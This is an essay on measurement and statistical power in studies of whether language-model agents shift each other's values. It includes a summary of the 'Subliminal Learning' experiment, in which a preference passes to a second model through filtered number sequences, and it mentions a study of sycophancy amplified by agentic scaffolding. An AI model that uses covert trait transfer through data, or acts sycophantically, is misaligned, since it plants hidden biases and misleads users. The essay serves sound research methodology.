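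The same influence can move a rating by fewer points near the end of a scale than in the middle. For example, adding 1.5 to the log-odds of an answer raises its probability from 50 to 82 per cent, a change of 32 points, but subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds of an answer that starts at 98 per cent lowers it only to 92, a change of 6 points. If the judge's ratings behave at all like probabilities, a value that starts near 10 will have a shallow slope even if the peers influence it as much as any other value.

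Other values fit this account. Hedonism, which covers pleasure and enjoying life, had an average slope of 0.42, as low as universalism's, though it has nothing to do with helping others. Social power also had one of the lowest slopes, and models presumably score near the bottom on it, given questions such as whether they feel the need to control others. The steepest slopes were for preserving one's public image (1.05) and detachment (0.99), and a model may have no firm view on either. This pattern could mean that slopes are shallow wherever a model starts near either end of the scale. It could also mean that models really do resist changing their strongest views. Comparing each slope with the model's starting score and refitting the lines in log-odds would help distinguish these explanations.

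The end of the scale matters more in another experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which one agent outlined an opinion piece, a second drafted it and a third revised it. Only the first agent, the planner, was told to hold a value such as detachment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the outline, draft and final piece scored 7.00, 7.00 and 6.89 for detachment, against 3.00 at every stage when the planner had no such instruction. Liu and colleagues conclude that the value passed down the chain almost without loss. But 7 is the highest possible score, so the draft could have been much milder than the outline and still scored 7. The experiment clearly shows that the value reached the final piece, but it can't show that nothing was lost on the way, which is a claim of no change. A weaker instruction that put the outline at 5 would have left room for the later scores to fall or rise.

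Liu and colleagues say they measure only the values models express, and that connecting these to a model's internals or training is a separate problem. They also describe the slopes as comparisons that hold within their protocol, but elsewhere they call the slope a model's "intrinsic sensitivity". The more cautious description is better. Their method can show how finely a test of expressed stance responds to pressure, but a steep slope is not evidence that a disposition has changed.

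### A coarse scale and a judge who sees everything

Atif and colleagues included no condition known to produce drift in their simulated survey respondents. They found low rates of drift under strict scoring and even lower rates, 0.8 to 2.4 per cent, under a more lenient rule. How far these rates can be trusted therefore depends on how well their judge, Gemini-3-Flash, could detect drift.

The judge placed each agent on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival, meaning a priority on economic and physical security, to self-expression. Each scale had five labels, such as strongly traditional, leaning traditional and balanced. Both rules treated "strongly" and "leaning" as equivalent, so an agent that moved from strongly traditional to leaning traditional did not count as drifting, and the strict rule had only three categories per scale. Suppose agents' true positions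 are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with "balanced" covering 40 to 60. If every agent moves three points in the same direction, only the 6 per cent who start within three points short of a boundary change category. Gemma-4-E4B's drift of 6.4 per cent would then be equally consistent with a small movement by every agent and a large movement by one in 16.

The way the judge worked probably made drift harder to see. The two periods it labelled overlap, which dilutes any late change. The evaluation prompt also gave the judge an agent's entire history and asked for both sets of labels in a single reply, with the overall labels first. The judge therefore labelled the first two conversations after reading the later ones and writing the overall labels. Language models tend to stay consistent with what they have just written, so this order makes matching labels more likely.

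The judge's limited agreement with people supports the same conclusion. On 40 conversations, Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.67 with one annotator and 0.35 with the other. If a judge that noisy had labelled two periods independently, its errors alone would probably have moved far more than 2 to 6 per cent of agents to a different category. Either the judge is much more consistent with itself than with people, or its two sets of labels were not independent.

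Showing the judge each period in a separate call, in random order, would remove the tie. As a positive control, the researchers could then join the first three conversations of an agent that argued as a traditionalist to the last three of one that argued as a secularist, present them as a single history, and count how often the judge noticed the switch. To test the judge on smaller changes, they could replace only the final conversation, or follow a strongly traditional agent with a mildly traditional one.

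When agents did not express their assigned values in the first two conversations, Atif and colleagues concluded that they had failed to adopt the persona and then stayed stable. But the agents were already talking to other agents in those conversations, which averaged nearly ten turns each. An agent might have started with its assigned values and abandoned them by the end of the first conversation, and the researchers would have recorded it as never having expressed them. The prompts explain at least some of the failures, since the odds of failing were between three and five times as high for agents told to be persuasive. A short interview with each agent before its first conversation would show how many of the other failing agents began with the right values.

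How far the society appears to have moved depends on the starting point. The researchers assigned 10.3 per cent of agents a combination of traditional and survival values, and by the end the judge placed 39.2 per cent of the Gemma agents in that category. This is a large shift from the assigned profile, but the society hardly moved from its position in the opening conversations. Neither comparison uses the agents' own answers before contact as its baseline.

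The prompt also told the agents that values are "deeply ingrained" and take repeated engagement to change. An agent that followed this instruction would drift very little, whatever its partners said.

### What a forced choice leaves out

A two-point scale misses even more change. In the running example, each of A's answers counts as putting either honesty or kindness first. Before meeting B, A might advise someone to tell his friend plainly that the novel is bad. Afterwards, it might advise him to praise the best chapter, wait a week and then say that the book needs work. Both answers would count as honesty, although the second includes much of B's view.

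Forced choices also rule out refusing to choose and answers such as "it depends on whether he has already sent it to a publisher". If contact with B makes A more inclined to ask for details, A must still answer with one of two letters, and will pick whichever option it finds less bad. Researchers may then see no change in A's answers, or a shift whose direction means little. Recording A's reasons would reveal some of this, as would letting A answer "neither" or "it depends".

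The way researchers sample answers can also hide a change. Many studies set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero, so that it gives its most probable answer every time. A model that favours honesty with a probability of 0.95 and one that favours it with a probability of 0.55 would then both choose honesty, so A could lose nearly all of its preference without changing any of its answers. Asking ten times at a higher temperature, as in the example, makes the loss visible.

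Liu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking yes-or-no questions but letting the model answer in up to 50 words. One sample answer they gave their judge recommends originality but advises balancing it with wisdom, and is rated 7. An unqualified recommendation would be rated 10, but a bare yes or no would record both answers as the same. The finer scale also introduces errors by the judge. The judge's ratings differed from the average of two human raters by 0.79 points on average, so a half-point change on a single answer is not evidence of a real shift, though averaging over many answers can still reveal one of that size.

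### Two studies of one network

Moltbook is a social network, launched in January 2026, where AI agents post, comment and vote in topical communities while people look on. Two studies of its first weeks seem to disagree. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) found "profound inertia", with agents interacting a great deal but hardly influencing one another. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that agents drift after receiving social rewards and that communities develop shared norms.

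Both groups measured change with the same small model, which turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things get similar lists, and a similarity score close to 1 means two texts are very alike. But the groups compared different things.

| | Li and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to | 8 February 2026 | 28 February 2026 |
| Posts | 290,251 | 1,044,201 |
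| Event | The agent comments on a post | The agent publishes its most upvoted post |
| Compared before and after | Similarity of its own posts to the post it commented on | Similarity of its own posts to its self-description |
| Baseline | A random post from the same day | None for this comparison |
| Result | No shift beyond the baseline | Average similarity falls from 0.345 to 0.256 |

An agent could show both results at once if it drifted away from its self-description without moving closer to any particular post it had commented on.

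Li and colleagues' test would miss a lot of influence. They compared windows of posts before and after each comment, for example 20 on each side. If a comment affected only the agent's next post, averaging over 20 would shrink the effect to a twentieth. Agents that commented did so about 100 times on average in less than two weeks, so both windows would also contain the effects of many other exchanges. And agents presumably choose to comment on posts close to what they are already writing about. Their interest would normally fade afterwards, lowering the similarity and hiding a small pull toward the post. Comparing with a random post from the same day doesn't correct for this, because the agent didn't choose that post.

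The embedding is a weak measure of values because it mostly reflects subject matter. Two posts that argue opposite sides of the same question can have very similar embeddings. For example, when agents flooded the network with automated posts for trading tokens, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts in which agents in unrelated communities discussed the flood, and 305 of these were complaints. An embedding would probably place a complaint about token posts closer to the token posts than the agent's usual writing is, so hostility would look like convergence. Conversely, if an agent adopted its opponent's view of honesty but kept writing about honesty, the embedding might not show the change.

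Li and colleagues could test for this by planting a change. They could take a sample of agents, have a model rewrite some of each agent's later posts to adopt the view in the post the agent had commented on, and measure how many rewritten posts are needed to move the result off the baseline. Without that test, their finding is best read as a lack of lasting convergence in subject matter.

The drift that Feng and colleagues report has the opposite weakness, since it may not be a response to reward. Similarity to the self-description fell for 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents after their most upvoted post. But it also fell steadily over agents' first seven days, from 0.509 to 0.476, in a separate analysis that did not consider votes. If similarity declines with time, it will be lower after almost any date. A fair baseline would compute the same difference for a random post from each agent instead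 of the most upvoted one.

The token posts are a second possible cause. They made up 57.2 per cent of the dataset, and on 9 February agents published 356,389 of them, 96 per cent of that day's posts. An agent that published them would have moved away from its self-description for reasons unrelated to its popularity. Li and colleagues stopped collecting data on 8 February and removed any post that appeared more than 1,000 times, so their data contain far fewer token posts.

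Another check in *MoltNet* suggests that agents' posts were only weakly related to their self-descriptions to begin with. Feng and colleagues paired texts with the self-descriptions of random agents and found the similarity score that only 5 per cent of these pairs exceeded. When they compared the agents' real posts with the agents' own self-descriptions, 5.83 per cent exceeded that score. By this standard, agents' posts were barely more like their own self-descriptions than like a random agent's, so it is hard to say what the agents drifted from. The typical random pair scored 0.49, well above the 0.345 that agents averaged before their most popular post, so the two analyses must differ in the texts they used or in how they computed similarity.

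The finding about norms is compatible with inertia. Feng and colleagues grouped the posts in 189 communities by similarity and asked a judge model whether each group followed a recognisable pattern. At least one group did in 130 of the communities. But 85.6 per cent of agents were active in only one community, and agents averaged seven posts each. If agents followed a community's pattern from their first post, because of its description or their owners' instructions, the community would have a norm even though no agent had changed. Showing that agents acquire norms would require comparing newcomers' first posts with their later ones.

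Neither study measured the agents' values at the start, so neither can show whether agents with different values resisted each other's influence. The two studies differ mostly over which texts to compare.

### A null result with its own positive control

An experiment on training shows a better way to report that nothing passed between two systems. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained a second copy of the same model on them. After training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Copies trained on numbers from a model with no such instruction, the equivalent of a no-contact control, did not acquire the preference.

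The preference mostly failed to transfer when the model that wrote the numbers and the model trained on them had different base models. The main exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues say began training from the same initial weights. The failures alone could mean that the numbers carried no trace of the preference, that the training was too brief, or that asking about favourite animals was a poor test. But the preference did transfer when both models had the same base model, which makes these explanations much less likely.

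The full argument needs a control for each model. If numbers from model X fail to influence model Y, the researchers should show that the same numbers influence a copy of X, which proves that the numbers carry the preference. They should also show that numbers from a copy of Y influence Y, which proves that Y can acquire a preference this way and that the test can detect it. Even then, a control effect of nearly 50 points does little to rule out an effect of one or two points between different models.

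These experiments test influence through training, so they can't serve as a control for conversations between A and B, but researchers could adapt their design. Before concluding that B can't move A, they could have A debate a copy of itself instructed to favour tact about as strongly as B does. If the copy moves A by ten points and B doesn't move it, the dilemmas, format and scoring are unlikely to explain B's failure.

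## Sample size and the smallest change a study can detect

The smallest change a study can detect depends on how much the score varies by chance and how many independent observations the study averages. Researchers can use these two quantities to calculate in advance how large a change must be for them to have a good chance of finding it.

### Deriving the minimum detectable effect

Model A's average change over 200 dilemmas has a standard error of 1.41 points. A change is significant at the 5 per cent level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here is 2.77 points in either direction. Suppose contact with B really lowers A's score by exactly 2.77 points. If the team repeated the study many times, the observed changes would scatter around −2.77 and only half would be significant, so the study would have 50 per cent power to detect a change of that size.

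To reach 80 per cent, the true change has to lie further past the threshold. In a normal distribution, 80 per cent of values lie above a point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, so the true change must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors:

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For A, this is 2.8 × 1.41, or 4.0 points. For 90 per cent power, replacing 0.84 with 1.28 gives 4.6 points.

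| Dilemmas | Standard error (points) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 800 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of dilemmas, so halving the minimum detectable effect requires four times as many dilemmas. On a single dilemma, with ten answers before and ten after, A would have to change by about 56 points for the study to detect it.

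A study can detect a change smaller than its minimum detectable effect, but it usually won't. With 200 dilemmas, about 71 per cent of studies would find no significant change when the true fall was two points.

Small studies also exaggerate the changes they find, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. With 50 dilemmas, a measured fall has to exceed 5.5 points to be significant. If the true fall is four points, about 29 per cent of studies will find a significant fall, and all of those will overstate it. A literature of such studies would contain many reports that models don't move and a few that they move a lot, even though the true fall was four points in every study.

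### What a control costs

Researchers estimate how much B changed A by subtracting the change in the no-contact control from A's change. If the control is an independent experiment of the same size, its average change also has a standard error of 1.41 points. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(1.41² + 1.41²), or 2.0 points, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 4.0 to 5.6 points. Getting back to 4.0 with an independent control would take 400 dilemmas in each group.

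If both copies of A answer the same 200 dilemmas, the team can instead compare their second tests directly. Both copies start as the same frozen model, so any difference between their first-test scores is due to chance, and subtracting a separate first test from each copy's result only adds noise. Comparing only the second tests involves two noisy batches of answers instead of four, which brings the minimum detectable effect back to about 4.0. The team still needs a first test to show that A and B differed before they met.

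Giving A the same dilemmas before and after also lets the study detect smaller changes. Suppose A's tendency to favour honesty varies from dilemma to dilemma with a standard deviation of 30 points. If the second test used 200 new dilemmas, differences between the two sets would add noise and raise the minimum detectable effect to about nine points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question for this reason.

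### More dilemmas or more answers

A team with money for more testing can write more dilemmas or ask A to answer each one more often. Miller gives a formula that separates the two:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n)

Here n is the number of questions and K is the number of times each model answers each question. σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary. ω² measures how much the true difference between the models varies across questions. Miller wrote the formula for comparing two models, but it can also compare A before and after the exchange. ω² then measures how much the exchange's effect on A varies across dilemmas.

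Adding answers per question reduces only the σ terms, while adding questions reduces every term. Miller's worked example has 198 questions, with ω² = 1/9 and each σ² = 1/6. Increasing the answers per question from one to ten cuts the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. More answers would help little, since even an unlimited number would only lower it to 6.6.

In the running example so far, contact with B changes A by the same amount on every dilemma, so ω² is zero. If the true changes instead vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation of the observed changes is √(20² + 15²), or 25 points.

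| Dilemmas | Answers per dilemma in each test | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 200 | unlimited | 3.0 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1.6 |

The second and fourth designs both collect 20,000 answers per test, but the one with more dilemmas can detect a change half the size. However, it requires more exchanges between A and B, since each new dilemma needs its own.

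Answers also vary from one exchange to the next. A's ten answers after an exchange all follow the same transcript, so if B happened to argue unusually well that time, all ten will reflect it. Asking for 90 more answers after the same exchange won't average this out. That requires new exchanges, on the same dilemmas or others.

When a model answers immediately with a single word, researchers can sometimes read the probability it gave to each possible word. This removes the variation between repeated answers, though Miller notes that it doesn't suit tests where the model reasons first. Setting the temperature to zero is a poor substitute. In one of Miller's examples, a model's probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At zero temperature, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions, and collecting more answers to the same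 questions can't reduce that variance.

### What counts as one observation

This arithmetic assumes independent observations. The 200 dilemmas in the example are nearly independent because A and B discuss each one in a separate exchange. Suppose the team saves money by holding only ten long conversations between A and B and giving A 20 dilemmas after each. The team still has 200 changes to average, but the 20 that follow one conversation share its transcript. If B was persuasive in that conversation, A's answers may shift on most of them.

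The correlation between changes from the same conversation measures how much they have in common. If it is 0.2, a fifth of the variance in the changes comes from differences between conversations. The effective number of independent items is then

200 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2) = 200 / 4.8 ≈ 42

and the minimum detectable effect grows by √4.8, from 4.0 to 8.7 points. Even that is slightly optimistic. With only ten conversations, the team's estimate of how much conversations vary is itself uncertain, and allowing for this with Student's t distribution brings the figure to nearly ten points.

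Adding dilemmas to the same conversations barely helps. If A answered 100 dilemmas after each conversation, the 1,000 items would carry only as much information as 48 independent ones. Holding 40 conversations with five dilemmas each would give 200 items, equivalent to 111 independent ones, and lower the minimum detectable effect to 5.3 points.

The same problem affects standard benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for the grouping of questions by passage, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. The same adjustment nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages.

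When a design has several sources of variation, power may be easier to estimate by simulation than with a formula. Card and colleagues recommend assuming a true effect, generating artificial data with realistic noise, running the planned analysis on it and repeating this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs that give a significant result in the right direction. A simulation for A and B could include variation between dilemmas, exchanges and answers, as well as a judge model's errors.

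Sample size also includes the number of models and pairs of models. If a study tests only models A and B, its results support a claim only about A and B, however many dilemmas they discuss and however often the team repeats the exchanges. For the broader claim that models with different values tend to hold out against each other, each pair is a single observation, and one pair gives no information about how much pairs vary. Pairs that share a model are not independent, as when three models form three pairs and each model belongs to two of them.

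Models from one developer also tend to resemble one another. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether models acting as judges give the same verdict when an instruction is reworded. They used 25 judges from eight developers, including seven from a single developer, on four tasks: checking facts, rating the coherence of summaries, choosing the more relevant passage and choosing the better response. For each task, they measured the difference between how often a judge agreed with itself when the wording changed and when it stayed the same. Treating judges from the same developer as related made the standard errors about 1.4 to 1.6 times larger. Rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, but on two of them they could no longer show that the loss exceeded two percentage points, the smallest loss they considered meaningful.

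An earlier version of the study by Bellibatlu and colleagues used three judges from one developer. It found no meaningful effect of rewording on factual questions and concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. Neither finding held up in the larger study, and they withdrew the second. The three judges had behaved alike because they were related. Researchers could draw the wrong conclusion about stalemate in the same way if they used three value-divergent pairs built from one developer's models.

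### How sensitive evaluations are

Card and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2020, when researchers often compared language models on a set of tests called GLUE. On one of these tests, which had 1,725 examples, a comparison would have had 80 per cent power only if the new model beat the best existing one by at least 1.62 points. Papers claiming a new record had reported an average improvement of 0.63 points. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46 per cent of the reported improvements they examined came from comparisons with adequate power. Studies based on human ratings had a similar problem. In the most common design, three people rated each of 100 items. If ratings varied as much as they did in most of the datasets examined, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale.

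Many evaluations have too little statistical power. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how often eight safety test suites would detect a fall in a model's rate of harmful answers from 1 to 0.5 per cent. Power ranges from 14.9 per cent for a suite of 250 prompts to 59.3 per cent for one of 2,100. A two-sided test with 80 per cent power would need about 4,670 prompts per model. For audits of the brands that models recommend, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) finds that asking the same question five times gives only 15 to 23 per cent power to detect even a large effect on that question. Reaching 80 per cent would take 15 to 25 repeats. *evalci* (2026) reanalyses a public comparison of models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking are not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

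Some researchers do plan for small effects. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of a job, loan or university application, such as the applicant's religion, and checked whether a model's decision changed. They tested between 766 and 2,500 pairs of applications per feature and found many effects of only three to five percentage points. If researchers expect changes of that size in a study of A and B, a similar number of dilemmas would be suitable.

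In Arcuschin and colleagues' tables, "n.s." can mean either that a feature did not reach significance or that their software never proposed testing it on that model. To save money, the software also stops testing a feature early if it seems unlikely to reach significance. This is a sensible way to search for biases, but an "n.s." is not evidence that a model lacks that bias.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) compares models' answers to a workplace survey with those of 263 Lithuanian employees, and reports how small a difference its data could detect. For differences between groups of employees, the median minimum detectable effect was 0.45 standard deviations, and 81 per cent of the comparisons had too little power to detect a small difference (below 0.3).

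Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the minimum detectable effect. If researchers tested A on 56 values, with 200 questions for each, the simplest correction would divide the 5 per cent threshold by 56. A change would then have to lie 3.32 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the minimum detectable effect for each value would rise from 4.0 to 5.9 points. The correction protects against false claims of movement, but it also makes "no significant change" a more likely result for every value, so a stricter correction helps a team that wants to claim stalemate.

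*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) offers a rule that would also suit claims of stalemate. The rule applies to claims that compressing a model to save memory doesn't reduce its accuracy. An audit labels such a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" if the evaluation had too few items to show that any difference lies within a set margin, which is two percentage points unless the claim specifies another. A claim with this label may still be true, because the label only concerns the evidence for it.

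### A deadlock in 29 trials

In the preprint *Simulating Ideological Deadlock*, Google's Gemini played two characters with opposed, uncompromising views on a historical dispute. The characters argued for 15 rounds, and in a second phase a third character tried to mediate. The researchers ran 29 trials and scored every turn with LIWC-22, software that counts words in psychological categories. The mediator did not significantly increase the complexity of the characters' thinking (p = .312) or reduce the hostility between them (p = .300).

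These results are weak evidence that the mediator had no effect. If the researchers compared the two phases within each trial, which fits the other figures they report, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8/√29, or about 0.5 standard deviations. The p-values imply observed effects of about 0.2 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend from roughly 0.2 in the opposite direction to nearly 0.6 in the observed direction, so the mediator could have changed either measure by half a standard deviation.

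On a third measure, the characters gave up their dominant way of speaking once the mediator arrived, an effect of 0.724 standard deviations (p < .001). The first two results alone might have looked like a stalemate. The preprint describes the third as severe persona drift and concludes that models resolve conflict "through submission rather than intellectual synthesis". That conclusion requires the change in dominance to be larger than the change in complexity, which is less clear than the two p-values suggest. If the two measures vary independently, the gap between 0.72 and 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.28, so it falls just short of significance. A direct test would need the scores from each trial.

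More rounds per trial would not have helped much, because rounds from the same conversation are related. The first argument alone has 435 rounds across the 29 trials, but the reported figures suggest that the researchers rightly treated each trial as one observation. More trials would have narrowed the intervals, but only for Gemini playing these two characters in this dispute. One model played both sides, so the study has no pair of models with different values, and the deadlock began with an instruction to be uncompromising. The mediator may not have caused the drift. If the second phase always followed the first, the characters might have softened because the argument had gone on longer. Trials without a mediator would have tested this.

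### Power calculated after the result

When a test finds nothing significant, researchers sometimes calculate its "observed power", the power it would have if the true effect were exactly the observed one. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that this number adds nothing, because the p-value already determines it. A's observed fall of two points is 1.41 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.16 and an observed power of 29 per cent. Any other study with the same kind of test and the same p-value would have the same observed power, whatever its size. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50 per cent, and higher p-values correspond to lower power, so a non-significant result from such a test always appears to have had low power.

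*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this mistake when it reports an "achieved power" above 99 per cent for an observed difference of 12.8 percentage points. That figure adds no information beyond the difference being highly significant. The paper takes a better approach to a non-significant correlation across six models, giving a confidence interval from −0.85 to +0.70 and calling the result inconclusive.

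The true effect can exceed the minimum detectable effect even when a result is not significant. If a study had 80 per cent power to detect a four-point change in A and found nothing significant, A may still have changed by four points or more. Hoenig and Heisey give an example in which the observed effect is 2 and the standard error is 1.03. The result is not significant, although the study had 97 per cent power to detect an effect of 4. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data are still compatible with an effect of 4.

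This reasoning can even rank studies in the wrong order. Suppose two teams both observe a two-point fall, one with a standard error of 1.41 points and the other with 1.10. The second team's result is stronger evidence that A changed, because its p-value is 0.07, compared with 0.16 for the first. But the second team also has the smaller minimum detectable effect, 3.1 points instead of 4.0, so this reasoning could lead a reader to treat its non-significant result as better evidence that A did not change.

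Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that the usual criticism of power calculations made after a study applies to those that take the effect size from the study's own results. The figure of 0.5 standard deviations for the deadlock study depends only on the number of trials, 29, so the criticism doesn't apply to it. The figure shows that the study was too small to detect modest effects reliably, but the confidence intervals show which effects remain possible.

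Bellibatlu and colleagues compared each judge's result on each task with the minimum detectable effect for that result. Of the 87 results they considered reliable enough to interpret, 36 fell below it: none of the 19 for coherence, 10 of 24 for factual questions, 13 of 20 for choosing the better response and 13 of 24 for relevance. They call such results "uninformative rather than null". But 68 of the 87 were statistically significant by the study's own criterion, so at least 17 of the 36 must have been significant. This is possible because falling below the minimum detectable effect only means that an estimate is less than 2.8 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value above about 0.005.

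The count also groups very different results together. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the relevance task for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its agreement rose by 0.8 percentage points (confidence interval −0.4 to +2.2). When they reworded the task of choosing the better response for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its agreement fell by 2.3 points (confidence interval −5.8 to +1.2). Both changes are smaller than their minimum detectable effects (about 1.9 and 5.0 points). But the first interval excludes a loss of two points, the smallest the researchers considered meaningful, while the second includes losses of more than five.

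## Choosing the smallest change that matters

Bellibatlu and colleagues could interpret those intervals because they had chosen a smallest meaningful loss. A team studying models A and B likewise needs to choose a smallest effect of interest before it can claim that neither model moved.

Sample size can't determine the smallest change that matters. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* calls the smallest change that can reach significance the critical effect size. For A, it is 2.77 points with 200 dilemmas and 5.5 with 50, but a four-point fall would affect A's users just as much in either case. *Sample Size Justification* (2023), an overview of how researchers choose sample sizes, treats the smallest interesting effect and the smallest significant effect as separate questions.

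The size of a study often reflects its budget, so the smallest change it can detect may differ from the smallest change that matters to the team. Using the minimum detectable effect as the margin would also let weaker studies dismiss larger changes. A team with 50 dilemmas could dismiss a change of 7.9 points. With 20,000 dilemmas, the team could detect a change of 0.4 points but might have no reason to care about it. Deciding that three points matter also doesn't make a study able to detect a three-point change.

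### A share of the initial gap

The team could set the margin at 10 per cent of the initial 30-point gap between A and B, or three points. If A fell from 70 to 67, it would still be 27 points from B's starting position. The team can calculate this margin before the exchanges begin. *Using Anchor-Based Methods to Determine the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (Anvari and Lakens, 2021) mentions a similar approach in health and education research, where researchers may judge an intervention by how much of an existing performance gap it closes.

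A threshold of 5 or 20 per cent would be about as easy to defend as 10. The rule is also stricter for similar models than for dissimilar ones. The margin would be half a point for a pair five points apart and eight points for a pair 80 points apart, though an eight-point fall in A's honesty has the same consequences for its users whichever model caused it.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) used the gap between two groups of models to justify an equivalence margin in a different setting. Forty-seven people rated how faithfully ten models' answers to 62 questions matched expert reference answers. "Drift" here means distance from the reference, not change over time. On a scale where 100 is the greatest possible deviation, two models averaged 47 and 49 and the other eight averaged 78 to 81. To show that the eight were equivalent,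 the researchers set a margin of five points. They argued that this was negligible compared with the 30 to 48 points between the two groups across subject areas.

Their own results don't fit that range. The gap was 19.2 points for professional knowledge, and the published averages imply about 28 for safety. Five points is about a quarter of the smaller figure. The paper describes the margin as pre-specified, but the gap comes from the same ratings as the comparisons the margin was meant to test. The gap can't have justified a margin fixed beforehand unless a pilot had shown something similar. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) is about margins chosen after the data are in.

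Even if the gap had been known in advance, it wouldn't show that a five-point difference is unimportant to someone choosing among the eight models. If the two better models had been even better, the same reasoning would have allowed a wider margin, although the other eight were unchanged. The rating scale gives a more direct interpretation. One step on the scale equals 25 points of deviation, so a five-point difference would result if one rater in five marked an answer one step lower.

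Aledhari and colleagues also tried a margin of three points, and four of the 28 pairs no longer passed. It is unclear how all 28 passed at five points. The paper describes a test that treats two models' scores as independent, but under that assumption the published intervals imply that Llama and DeepSeek could truly differ by as much as 6.5 points. A test that compared the models question by question could have given narrower intervals.

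The reasoning works better for A and B than it did there, because their gap exists before they interact and contact might close it. But if each model moved three points toward the other, the gap would shrink by six points, or one fifth. A team that cares whether the two remain distinct needs a margin for the gap as well.

### A change that would alter a decision

In a running example by Patra and Jha, a school district tests a reading app and decides beforehand that a gain below 0.2 standard deviations wouldn't justify the licence fees and teachers' time. The district bases this margin on what it would do with the result.

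A publisher that uses A to answer 10,000 letters a month from new writers might set a similar margin. Its editors check every reply that puts kindness above honesty. At A's present score, they check 3,000 replies a month and have time for 3,500. If the score fell by more than five points, some of these replies would go unchecked, so five points is a reasonable margin for this publisher.

This is the best kind of justification when available, because anyone who disputes the margin can check the staffing figures. But the margin depends on the publisher's staffing. A publisher whose editors had time for only 3,100 replies would need a margin of one point. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list all its uses, and would have to choose a few important ones and adopt the strictest margin among them. The editors' workload also can't justify a limit on a rise in honesty, which would need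 a separate reason, such as complaints from writers.

### An outside judgement as an anchor

Clinical researchers often judge a change on a questionnaire by asking patients whether they feel different. The patient's answer is the anchor, and the average change in score among those who report a small difference becomes the margin. Anvari and Lakens applied this method to a standard mood questionnaire. They had 775 people rate their positive and negative feelings from 1 to 5, twice, two to five days apart. The second time, participants also said whether they felt much less positive than before, a little less, the same, a little more or much more, and they answered the same question about negative feelings.

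Among people who said they felt "a little more" positive, ratings had risen by only 0.08 points on average. But among people who said they felt "the same", ratings had fallen by 0.18, probably because ratings tend to fall when people answer a questionnaire a second time. Relative to that group, feeling a little more positive corresponded to a rise of 0.26 points and feeling a little less positive to a fall of 0.39. Without this comparison, Anvari and Lakens would have set the upward threshold too low, at 0.08 points instead of 0.26.

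The anchor, people's judgements of change, was imperfect. It correlated with their change in score at 0.47 for positive feelings and 0.42 for negative ones, slightly below the 0.5 that some researchers recommend. Anvari and Lakens advise against applying their thresholds to other populations and prefer that researchers repeat the method with their own measure.

For a language model, the anchor could be a known difference between two versions. Suppose A's developer once replaced it with a version that scored two points lower on the same dilemmas. If people compared the two versions' answers without knowing which was which and judged them equally honest, a two-point change would seem tolerable. If they judged the new version slightly less honest, two points would be an estimate of the smallest difference people notice. The comparison is essential because a lack of complaints about the new version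 might only mean that nobody had looked, or that it was better at something else. Asking A whether it has changed would be a poor substitute, since models' descriptions of themselves only weakly predict their behaviour.

When a claim is about what people notice, a suitable threshold is the smallest change they can notice. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study of the hypothesis that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. Redness increased in the 22 women measured, but by too little for men to see, which refuted the hypothesis.

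A change in a model can matter without being noticeable. If A fell by three points, someone who read 20 of its answers would find, on average, fewer than one that put something different first. Across a million answers, the same fall would change 30,000.

### Conventional effect sizes and retest noise

Researchers who have no better basis for choosing a margin often use 0.2 standard deviations, which the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed as a small effect. Anvari and Lakens point out that Cohen called his benchmarks arbitrary and recommended them only as a last resort.

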